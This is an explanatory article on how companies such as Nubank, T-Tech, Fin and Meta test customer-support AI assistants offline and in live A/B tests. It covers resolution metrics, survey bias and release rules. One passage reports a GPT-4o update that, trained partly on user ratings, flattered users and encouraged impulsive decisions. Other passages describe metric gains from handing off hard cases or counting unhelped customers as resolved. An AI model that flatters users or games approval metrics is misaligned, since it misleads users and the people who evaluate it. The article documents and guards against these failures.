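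Fin didn't slow its assistant down. At $0.99 per resolution, a two-point rise in the resolution rate would have brought in about $200 more per 10,000 conversations, but Tabacof says the businesses paying for Fin want the best experience for their users. A slow assistant also looks bad in a sales demonstration. By March 2025, the median wait for the start of a reply was seven seconds, 60% below its peak.

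### Asking or guessing

Asking more or fewer clarifying questions can also change an assistant's resolution rate without making it more helpful. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 customers send a vague message such as "My card isn't working." Version A asks each of them what happens when they try to pay. Forty never reply, and under Fin's rules those conversations don't count as resolved. Of the 60 who reply, 45 get the right answer and 15 ask for a human.

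Version B guesses. It also gives 45 of the 100 customers the right answer, but 25 of the other 55 leave without complaining and count as soft resolutions, so B has 70 resolutions from this group and A has 45. If the other 900 conversations go equally well in both arms, B's resolution rate is 2.5 points higher, though both versions solved the same number of problems.

A team can spot this by comparing how often each version asks a question. Comparing only the conversations without questions would be unfair, because that would exclude the vague requests that version A asked about but keep version B's. Tabacof describes a better approach, in which the Fin team revises the new version's prompt, checks offline that it asks about as many questions as the old one, and repeats the live test. Any remaining difference must have another cause. But if the questions are the improvement, equalizing them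 also removes the benefit, and the team has to judge the new version with its original prompt by repeat contacts or a review of soft resolutions.

Replies to a chatbot's other questions can inflate the count of positive feedback. Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025) gives the example of a customer whose card was locked. Fin explained that only a human could unlock it, offered a transfer and asked, "Is that what you were looking for?" The customer replied "Yes please", meaning the transfer, but the language model that classified feedback labelled the reply as praise for the answer.

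When Intercom rechecked 5,000 classifications with Claude Sonnet 4, the two labels differed for about 14% of those originally marked positive. An error rate that is the same in both arms mostly makes a difference between them harder to detect. But if the new version offers more transfers or asks more yes-or-no questions, more "yes" replies will be misread as positive in its arm. Testers should check a sample of positive replies from each arm.

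### Handing over the hard cases

An assistant can also improve its scores by passing hard conversations to humans. Suppose it satisfies 54 of 60 customers with easy problems (90%) and 16 of 40 with hard ones (40%), so its overall satisfaction rate is 70%. A new version gives the same answers but passes 30 of the hard cases to humans. Of the 70 customers it keeps, it satisfies 54 with easy problems and 4 with hard ones, or 83%.

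Gupta and colleagues, writing about Nubank, say a team can usually raise satisfaction by accepting a lower self-serve rate, for instance by transferring hard cases or frustrated customers directly to humans. Nubank measures satisfaction by asking customers after a support conversation how likely they are to recommend the company. Its card-delivery agent gained 37 points on this measure, but the agent's self-serve rate also rose by 29 points, so handing over more cases can't explain the gain.

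The trade-off also affects comparisons with human staff. In four of Nubank's five deployments, the AI agent's satisfaction score was within about ten points of the human experts' score. But the experts receive the cases that the agent hands off, which probably lowers their score. The gap could be larger on equally difficult cases.

The remedy is to score every customer assigned to each arm, whether the chatbot or a human finished the conversation. In the example, the new version's satisfaction rate is 64% if humans satisfy 6 of the 30 customers they receive, 70% (the same as the old version) if they satisfy 12, and 76% if they satisfy 18. In the last case, the team can weigh the gain against the extra staff time.

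A low figure is possible because a human can't always rescue a conversation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment with 647 support workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Some handled all their chats themselves, while others supervised an AI agent that took the simpler ones. According to *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, from the Tuck School of Business, workers could preserve service quality when the agent had reached its limits. When the customer was already frustrated, the outcome was generally bad, partly because workers expected to fail and made less effort.

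In the same experiment, counting only the AI agent's chats would have missed a benefit to other customers. The agent could take fewer than 10% of chats, and faster service in those chats didn't improve the customers' experience. But chats that went straight to humans became slightly faster and got better ratings. Across all 680,676 chats, service was faster, with no material change in quality.

Live ratings may have made T-Tech's new agent look worse than it was. Stoianov and colleagues report that average satisfaction fell from 4.45 with the old bot to 4.38 with the new agent, although the agent had fewer errors and repeat contacts. The agent also finished many conversations that the old bot would have passed to staff. If those conversations were harder, the agent's average rating could be lower even if it served every type of customer better.

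Even a count of all assigned customers can miss some of the harm from a new version, because the two arms often share human staff. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes tests in which one pool of operators handled escalations from both arms. This keeps the comparison fair, since neither arm gets better operators. But if the new version sends more customers to the queue, people in both arms wait longer, and the difference between the arms doesn't include that delay. The team should also track total waiting time as the new version's share of traffic grows.

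### Who answers the survey

Satisfaction scores can change because different customers answer the survey. Suppose each version of the chatbot satisfies 700 of its 1,000 customers. With the old version, 10% of the satisfied customers and 20% of the others answer, giving 70 good ratings and 60 bad ones. The new version ends with a friendlier message, and 15% of its satisfied customers answer, while the others respond at the same rate as before. It gets 105 good ratings and 60 bad ones. The satisfaction score rises from 54% to 64%, though both versions satisfied the same number of customers.

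Comparing response rates between arms is the simplest check. In Fin's latency experiment, more customers answered the survey after longer delays, so the unchanged score doesn't prove that satisfaction stayed the same. Equal rates wouldn't prove it either, since different kinds of people may answer in each arm. If the rates differ, the team can rely more on outcomes it can observe for everyone, such as repeat contacts, or phone a random sample of non-responders from each arm.

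### Novelty and season

Regular users may react to a new version because it is new. They may try more questions out of curiosity, or ask for a human because the chat looks unfamiliar. To check, the team can compare the arms among first-time customers, who have never seen the old version. Among returning customers, it can see whether the difference shrinks from their first conversation to their third. Most people rarely contact support, so this second check can take months. In the meantime, the company can release the new version and keep a small random group on the old one.

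An effect can shrink for reasons other than novelty wearing off. The 5.1-point gain in Airbnb customers solving their own problems came from a test on 5% of users, and Zhao and colleagues report a smaller gain when more users joined. The first estimate was so uncertain that chance alone could explain the drop.

Seasonal changes affect both arms of a randomized test alike, but the result may apply only to the period of the test. A version that is better at tracking parcels could win easily in December and make no difference in March. Breaking the result down by topic helps because the team can then weight each topic by its share of a normal year's traffic.

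### When the measure becomes the target

In all these cases, the company wanted to solve more problems but measured something else. Goodhart's law predicts that such a measure will become a less reliable guide to the goal once people optimize for it, which can happen even if nobody tries to cheat.

Suppose each change a team tests has two effects on the resolution rate. It alters the share of problems that are really solved, and it alters the share of customers who leave unhelped but count as resolved. If the effects are independent and follow normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations *r* and *f*, then, ignoring sampling error, the real part of a measured gain is on average:

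real share = *r*² / (*r*² + *f*²)

Early on, real improvements are easy to find. If *r* is 1 percentage point and *f* is 0.5, then 80% of a typical measured gain is real. Later, after the team has made the obvious improvements, *r* might fall to 0.25 points while *f* stays the same, and then only 20% of a typical measured gain is real. The metric and the tests haven't changed, but most of the measured improvement now comes from customers who left unhelped.

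One example is a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT, a general assistant rather than a support bot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Offline tests had generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout.

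One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI also looks at in its A/B tests. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company has since added one and says it will block a release over problems such as hallucination or deception even when the A/B results are good.

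A support team can protect itself by keeping one measure out of both training and day-to-day decisions. For example, experts could review 400 random soft resolutions each quarter to estimate how many were real. If the reported resolution rate has risen by six points over a year but the estimated real rate hasn't changed, the team should stop releasing changes based on the reported rate.

### Testing on customers

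A fair objection to live tests is that they expose real people to errors, whereas a hallucination in an offline test harms nobody. Customers usually don't know they are in an experiment, and some in Fin's first conversation-history test received false promises about refunds.

The main reply is that releasing a change without a test exposes every customer to its faults. If a new version makes a false promise in one extra conversation in 200, a company with 10,000 conversations a day would produce 50 more false promises a day after a full release. A test on 1% of traffic would produce one extra every two days. Nubank used offline scores to exclude unpromising card-delivery variants, then started each of the others at 1%. Offline tests might also have spared some of Fin's customers the extra hallucinations. Tabacof says both offline and live experiments revealed them, but doesn't say which came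 first.

Small tests take longer to reveal a fault, so the team should decide in advance what results will stop a test. If reviewers normally confirm two serious hallucinations in 1,000 conversations, the team could agree to pause if they find six or more in the new version's first 1,000. A version no worse than the old one would trigger the pause less than 2% of the time. A version with four times the usual rate would trigger it about 81% of the time, but one with double the rate would do so only about 21% of the time. The rule therefore guards only against large increases. A single hallucination may also be reason enough to pause if it promises money that the company doesn't owe.

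The company knows which customers were in the test, so it can also contact those who got a wrong answer and honour promises they relied on. After the Air Canada ruling, it may have to honour those promises anyway. Some requests, such as reports of fraud, may be too risky to include in an early test.

Fin's latency experiment is harder to justify than most because it deliberately made the service worse for customers in the slower arms, who could not expect to benefit. Fin limited the harm by slowing only one conversation in ten and assigning each conversation to an arm separately. It received no complaints about speed that it could trace to the test, though customers lose time even when they don't notice a delay.

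Making such a delay permanent could also mislead users. Tan and colleagues warn that an artificial pause can lead people to overestimate how much thought went into an answer, and that novices may be especially likely to trust the system too much. They recommend that companies either tell users when the timing is set to influence their judgement or let users control it.

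## Whether offline scores predict live results, and how to decide on a release

Companies could expose fewer customers to bad versions if offline scores reliably predicted live results. Two 2026 studies of support assistants had different results. At Nubank, versions with fewer offline failures satisfied more customers. At T-Tech, one version did clearly better than another on one offline measure but worse with customers.

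### Nubank's card-delivery versions

For its transactional net promoter score, Nubank asks customers after a conversation how likely they are to recommend the company, on a scale from 0 to 10. Bain, the consulting firm that promotes the measure, defines the score as the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6. If 45% of customers answer 9 or 10 and 35% answer 6 or less, the score is 10. A 37-point gain could mean that those shares changed to 65% and 18%.

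Gupta and colleagues compared about ten versions of the card-delivery agent with the original, V0, which could only search the knowledge base and transfer customers to a human. They plotted each version's change in average failure rate, as scored by Nubank's calibrated offline judges, against its change in live satisfaction score. V8 and V10 cut offline failures by about 20–25 points and had the largest satisfaction gains, up to 37 points. V6 barely improved on either measure. The self-serve rate also tended to rise as offline failures fell.

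Ten versions are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If the correlation in a sample of ten were 0.8, its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.34 to 0.95. That interval assumes the versions are independent, but each of Nubank's built on earlier ones.

Later versions also gained tools for tracking deliveries, looking up customer data and reissuing cards. The team could have predicted without an offline score that an agent able to reissue cards would fail fewer offline tests about reissuing them and please customers who need one. It is harder to predict which of two prompts will work better with the same tools. The closest evidence on whether offline scores help with that is a comparison of versions built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The GPT-5 version failed less often on every offline test except conciseness and also did better live, but this is only one pair.

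Nubank used the same offline scores to screen out weak versions, so the plot can't show how many low-scoring versions would have done well with customers.

The company has since used this method for four more agents:

| Agent | Change in satisfaction score | Satisfaction compared with human experts | Change in self-serve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +37 | −10 | +29 |
| Debt management | +40 | −23.6 | +2.9 |
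| Credit limits | +4.5 | −7.1 | +7.5 |
| Card management | +38.3 | −1.1 | +4.8 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −6.2 | −1.5 |

All five agents had fewer offline failures and higher satisfaction, but larger drops in failures didn't always come with larger gains in satisfaction. The debt agent's failure rate fell by only 3.5 points, while its satisfaction score rose by 40. The credit-limit agent cut two kinds of failure by 15 and 11 points, but its satisfaction score rose by only 4.5. A team can't assume that a given offline improvement will produce the same live improvement for every agent. Gupta and colleagues attribute the fall in the last agent's self-serve rate to failed requests to the language model, a fault that scoring stored answers would probably miss.

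### T-Tech's candidates

Stoianov and colleagues tested their candidates offline on 500 stored T-Tech conversations, randomly sampled from those the old bot had passed to human operators. They used GPT-5.5 to judge whether the text answers contained hallucinations and whether every next step addressed the customer's need.

One of the four candidates was GPT-5.5. The other three were trained versions of Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open model. One of these learned to imitate GPT-5.5's answers. The other two were trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote several answers to each conversation and training favoured those with the highest reward. One was rewarded partly for answers that resembled operators' templates. The other, which T-Tech eventually chose, was rewarded mainly for answers that were supported by the evidence and covered verified facts from operators' replies.

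T-Tech then ran a nine-day live trial with 19,118 customers. It randomly assigned them to five arms of 3,778–3,919 each, one of which used the old scripted bot.

| Version | Offline answers flagged | Offline need addressed | Offline text answers | Live automation rate | Change in operator time per customer | Live critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bot | – | – | – | 63.3% | – | – |
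| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 86.0% | 71.7% | 85.2% | −29.2% | not reported |
| Trained on GPT-5.5's answers | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| Trained to match templates | 23.5% | 72.4% | 78.2% | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
| Chosen version | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

GPT-5.5 automated the most conversations, but its 0.8-point lead over the chosen version is within the margin of error of about ±1.6 points. T-Tech wanted its own model to control costs and avoid depending on an outside provider.

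None of the offline measures ranked all four candidates correctly. The chosen version came last on the share of needs addressed but second in the live test. The hallucination rate ranked the three Qwen versions in the right order, which would happen by chance one time in six, but it wrongly ranked GPT-5.5 third.

### Why matching templates failed

T-Tech built the templates by sorting conversations into 15 common situations and writing an ideal answer for each, with placeholders for amounts and dates. A GPT-5.5 judge compared the template-trained version with the chosen version on a separate set of conversations, with each pair presented in both orders. The template-trained version won 74.2% of the non-tied comparisons (95% interval 69.9–78.5%). It also scored higher when the judge rated each answer alone (0.494 vs. 0.389).

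On 1,500 other pairs, the judge's choices agreed reasonably well with the majority choice of three people (kappa 0.63). But in the live trial, the template-trained version automated 78.6% of conversations, compared with 84.4% for the chosen version, and saved less than half as much operator time.

This shows that a judge can match people's judgments about which answer is better and still pick the version that automates fewer conversations. It doesn't prove that an operator's style puts customers off, because the template-trained version also hallucinated more and its reward differed in other ways.

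Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, argues more generally in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that to skip the live test, a team needs evidence that differences in offline scores between versions have predicted differences in live results across many past changes. Agreement between offline scores and human graders doesn't provide that evidence. He checked 183 past changes in the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of headline experiments from a media site. The link between offline and live effects was weak even though both were measured precisely, and his rule sent every change to a live test.

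### The product test

T-Tech next compared the chosen version with the old bot for eight days, assigning 45% of eligible traffic to each.

| Outcome | Old bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 17,552 | 17,745 |
| Automation rate | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Operator time per customer | 134 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Messages per conversation | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
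| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Mean satisfaction | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Negative ratings | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey response rate | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| Reviewed interactions with an error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

Automation rose by 17.5 points, with a 95% interval of 16.4–18.8. The agent had one tool that the old bot lacked, a search for missing applications. It used this tool in only 2% of conversations, so the tool can directly explain at most two points of the gain.

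The repeat-contact figures support the conclusion that the agent solved more problems, though its advantage shrank from 5.2 points after two days to 2.9 after five. For some customers, the agent apparently delayed a repeat contact rather than preventing it. A team that checked only the 48-hour figure would have overestimated the lasting benefit.

The small fall in satisfaction was not statistically significant. It is also hard to interpret, because only about one customer in ten answered the survey and the response rate differed between arms.

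### Why 8.6% offline became 0.6% live

During the candidate trial, human assessors found unsupported factual claims in only 0.6% of the chosen version's answers, although the offline judge had flagged 8.6%. The offline test used only conversations that the old bot had failed to handle, while the live sample also included easy ones.

The offline and live tests also used different raters. The offline judge was a single language model. When T-Tech tried three other models as judges on the same answers, two of them flagged far fewer. The live assessors were trained staff who didn't know which version they were reading, and an error category counted only if three of five assessors chose it.

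The definitions probably explain much of the gap. The offline rate includes distorted evidence and broken response rules, such as revealing one customer's bonus to another. Breaking it down by type gives a closer comparison:

| | Trained on GPT-5.5's answers | Chosen version |
|---|---|---|
| Offline: facts from outside the evidence | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Offline: distorted evidence | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| Offline: contradicted evidence | 0.2% | 0.2% |
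| Offline: broken response rule | 12.2% | 6.3% |
| **Offline: any flag** | **13.6%** | **8.6%** |
| **Live: unsupported factual claims** | **5.0%** | **0.6%** |

An answer can have several flags, so the figures for each type add up to more than the total. For both versions, the live rate is close to the offline rate for facts from outside the evidence. But an assessor could reasonably count some distortions as unsupported claims, so the match may be partly luck.

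The offline test predicted which version would make fewer unsupported claims but underestimated the difference. The imitation-trained version was 1.6 times as bad by overall flag rate, but the assessors found it about eight times as bad.

### Which offline scores to trust

Nubank's judges looked for failures that can directly prevent the agent from solving the problem, such as not reissuing a card or not collecting a full address. T-Tech's template score measured resemblance to a good answer, but an answer can follow the template and still give the customer the wrong date. Together, the studies suggest that counting task-specific failures may predict live results where resemblance to a human answer does not. This is only a hypothesis based on two companies, and T-Tech's results partly contradict it. T-Tech also measured failure to address the customer's need, which is task-specific, and that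 measure ranked the chosen version last.

The live effect of changing a search component can be easier to predict. Fin's new model for ordering search results put 72.0% of the relevant passages in the top ten, up from 63.6%. When Fin replayed 1,500 recent conversations, the share of cited passages that fitted into the assistant's context rose from 67.7% to 69.8%. The live resolution rate then rose too. All three measures improved, but the second gain was smaller than the first, so the first test would have been a poor guide to the size of the improvement.

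*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind. It compares offline and live results for 489 pairs of versions of a general assistant at Meta, drawn from 27 experiments. The offline score started with a model's prediction of whether a user would return within six hours. The researchers then adjusted this score using other information available before the live test, including whether the new version ran on a more capable model than the old one.

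The adjusted score made predictions for 75 of the 113 pairs tested after the team had fixed the method. Fifty-eight were right, 17 were for pairs whose live results were inconclusive, and none were in the wrong direction. The unadjusted score was in the wrong direction 31 times, always for pairs of models that differed in capability. When the models were equally capable, as they usually are when a team edits a prompt, the adjustment made no clear difference. Five other offline evaluators in use at Meta all did worse on a shared set of comparisons.

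Li and colleagues recommend using the offline score to choose which versions to test live, and using the live test to decide whether to launch. A support team would need a different target, since a customer who returns within six hours probably still has the problem.

### Deciding when to skip a live test

A team with enough past tests can estimate how much an offline score reveals. Schultzberg proposes a rule that sorts changes into those to ship, those to test and those to drop. In simplified form, it depends on this probability:

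chance of no live gain = Φ(−*bx* / *s*)

Here *x* is the offline improvement, *b* is the average live gain per point of offline improvement, and *s* is the typical size of the live effect that the offline score misses. Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value.

Suppose that in past changes, each 1-point drop in the offline failure rate came with a 0.2-point gain in the resolution rate, and that *s* is 1 point. A version that lowers the failure rate by 5 points has a predicted gain of 1 point but a 16% chance of no gain, so it needs a live test. A version that lowers it by 10 points has only a 2% chance of no gain. A team willing to accept a 5% risk could ship that version without a test if it resembles the past changes and its hallucinations have not increased.

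Random error in the past results makes a real link look weaker, so the estimates of *b* and *s* have to allow for it. Schultzberg's method subtracts this error first. A team with ten past tests, like Nubank's, probably can't estimate either number well enough and should keep testing.

### A release rule

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the written rule Spotify uses for its product tests. A change is recommended for release only if at least one main metric improves significantly, every guardrail stays within its margin, no metric gets significantly worse, and the test passes its quality checks. The third condition catches cases that the second misses. For example, a rise in repeat contact of 1 point, give or take 0.5, is within a 2-point margin but is still significantly worse.

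A support team can add offline tests and expert review to such a rule:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Offline floor | The judge flags at most 20% of answers to hard cases, and no fixed failure returns |
| Serious errors | The 95% interval for critical errors in live conversations stays below 5% |
| Main metric | The resolution rate rises, and the interval excludes zero |
| Guardrails | The interval rules out a rise of more than 2 points in repeat contact or 0.5 points in confirmed hallucinations |
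| Test quality | The arms have the expected sizes, and no conversations are missing |
| Expert review | Reviewers read a random sample and can block the release by giving a written reason |

The team should set these numbers before the test. It also needs a larger test than the main metric alone requires, because a good version has to pass on every metric. Suppose a test has one main metric and three guardrails, and a good version has an 80% chance of passing each. If the metrics are independent, the version passes all four only 41% of the time. With ten guardrails, its chance of passing the guardrails alone is below 11%.

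Schultzberg and colleagues solve this by dividing the accepted risk of missing a good version among the metrics. With four metrics and a total risk of 20%, each gets 5%. In the earlier example of a two-point gain in resolution, this raises the required sample from 7,900 to about 13,100 conversations per arm. Each extra guardrail therefore requires more traffic, so a team should include only those whose failure would stop a release.

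The experts' power to block a release is based on OpenAI's experience with a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. Before that release, OpenAI measured hallucination mainly to track progress, not to block launches. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, so a team should test the exact combination it plans to release.

### Applying the rule to T-Tech

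A 20% limit on the hallucination rate would have kept the template-trained version out of the live trial, with no loss to T-Tech. A 15% limit would also have excluded GPT-5.5, which automated the most conversations. The limit should therefore be loose, particularly since the measured rate depends so much on the judge. T-Tech used no fixed limit. It shortlisted versions by their offline scores and had specialists read responses in 20 conversations before the live tests.

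The next test is the limit on critical errors. Assessors reviewed 800 live conversations from each trained version. The upper ends of the intervals for the critical error rate were 1.8% for the chosen version, 4.1% for the template-trained version and 4.6% for the imitation-trained version, so all three pass a 5% limit. GPT-5.5 has no published rate, so it can't pass.

But 5% is a generous limit. The product test implies about 4,900 eligible conversations a day. At that volume, the imitation-trained version would make about 150 critical errors a day at its rate of 3.1%, compared with 44 for the chosen version at 0.9%. Stating the limit as a daily number makes it easier for managers to see what they are accepting.

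The chosen version also automated a larger share of conversations than the imitation-trained one, by 2.2 percentage points (about ±1.7), so it was the best of the three. Its rate of critical errors remained low in the later product test, at 0.7%.

The test collected too few ratings to make satisfaction a precise guardrail. The response rates imply about 1,770 ratings for the old bot and 1,560 for the agent, so the 1.6-point rise in negative ratings has a margin of about ±2.7 points, and the true rise could be over 4 points. If the release rule had required ruling out a rise of more than 3 points, T-Tech could not have released the agent, despite fewer errors and fewer repeat contacts.

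That would probably have been the wrong decision, because the survey reached few customers and the agent kept many conversations that the old bot would have handed over. A team can avoid this problem by treating poor ratings as a reason to investigate and setting strict limits only on outcomes it can observe for every customer. It has to decide this before the test, because a 3-point limit would have meant little if T-Tech had dropped it after seeing the result.

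### When resolution and hallucination both rise

Suppose a new version raises the resolution rate from 70% to 73%. Reviewers read 2,000 random conversations from each arm and confirm hallucinations in 1.0% of the old version's conversations and 1.6% of the new version's. The rise of 0.6 points has a margin of error of about ±0.7 points, so it isn't statistically significant. But the true rise could be as high as 1.3 points, well above the 0.5-point limit, so the team shouldn't release the new version.

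The main objection to holding back the new version is that it gives up a large benefit to avoid a small harm. Per 10,000 conversations, the new version produces 300 more resolutions and about 60 more hallucinations, many of which may be harmless. Keeping the old version also hurts the customers whose problems the new one would have resolved.

The team can first check how much of the gain is real by counting every conversation with a confirmed hallucination as unresolved in both arms. If all of these conversations had originally been counted as resolved, the gain falls from 3.0 to 2.4 points. Most of the gain remains, so the new version is worth fixing.

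The reviewers should then sort the hallucinations by the harm they could cause. Sixty wrong menu names matter less than six false promises of refunds. If most of the increase comes from one topic, the team can hand that topic to humans or change the prompt, as Fin did after its false refund promises, and run a new test. If the team decides that the 0.5-point limit was too strict for harmless errors, it can set separate limits by severity for the new test. It shouldn't use the new limits to approve the old result, because limits chosen after seeing a result can be set to let almost any version pass.

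### Returning failures to the dataset

Gupta and colleagues describe two cycles at Nubank. In the fast one, an offline judge finds a failure, such as a missing address check. The team traces it to one part of the prompt, fixes that part and runs the evaluation again. In the slow one, live results reveal a problem the offline tests missed, such as lower satisfaction in one group of customers, and the team may add a procedure or redesign a tool.

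T-Tech turned reviewers' comments into new tests. Its assessors read 674 answers that an agent had written to real past conversations and described the problems in their own words. The team removed comments that were matters of taste, grouped the rest and wrote 14 yes-or-no checks. It kept the ten that flagged more than 5% of the agent's conversations and flagged the agent significantly more often than human operators. These checks covered errors such as leaving out the next step when a payment was late.

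Replacing a general score for following rules with these checks in the training reward raised the share of customers' needs addressed from 60.5% to 70.5%. The hallucination rate fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the agent gave more text answers.

Reviews should continue after the release. In the first 25 days, T-Tech's assessors recorded errors in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations, or 12.1%, compared with 9.3% of reviewed interactions in the product test. Weekly satisfaction averaged about 4.1, compared with 4.38 in the test. Stoianov and colleagues warn that the traffic and review samples may differ, so these figures don't prove that the agent got worse. Keeping 1–2% of customers on the old version for a few weeks would help a company tell whether the agent got worse or the questions changed.

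The team can add each confirmed failure to the fixed set. If the offline judge passed the answer, the team should also add it to the examples used to check the judge. Otherwise, the next version could repeat the error and pass again.

The team should also record the offline and live results of every version it tests, including the failures. It can use estimates from this record to decide which changes need a live test. The record will be biased if only versions with good offline scores reach customers, as at Nubank. The team could occasionally run a 1% trial of a version that scored poorly for style or completeness, but not for hallucinations or serious errors, to see whether the minimum offline score is rejecting versions that customers would find useful.
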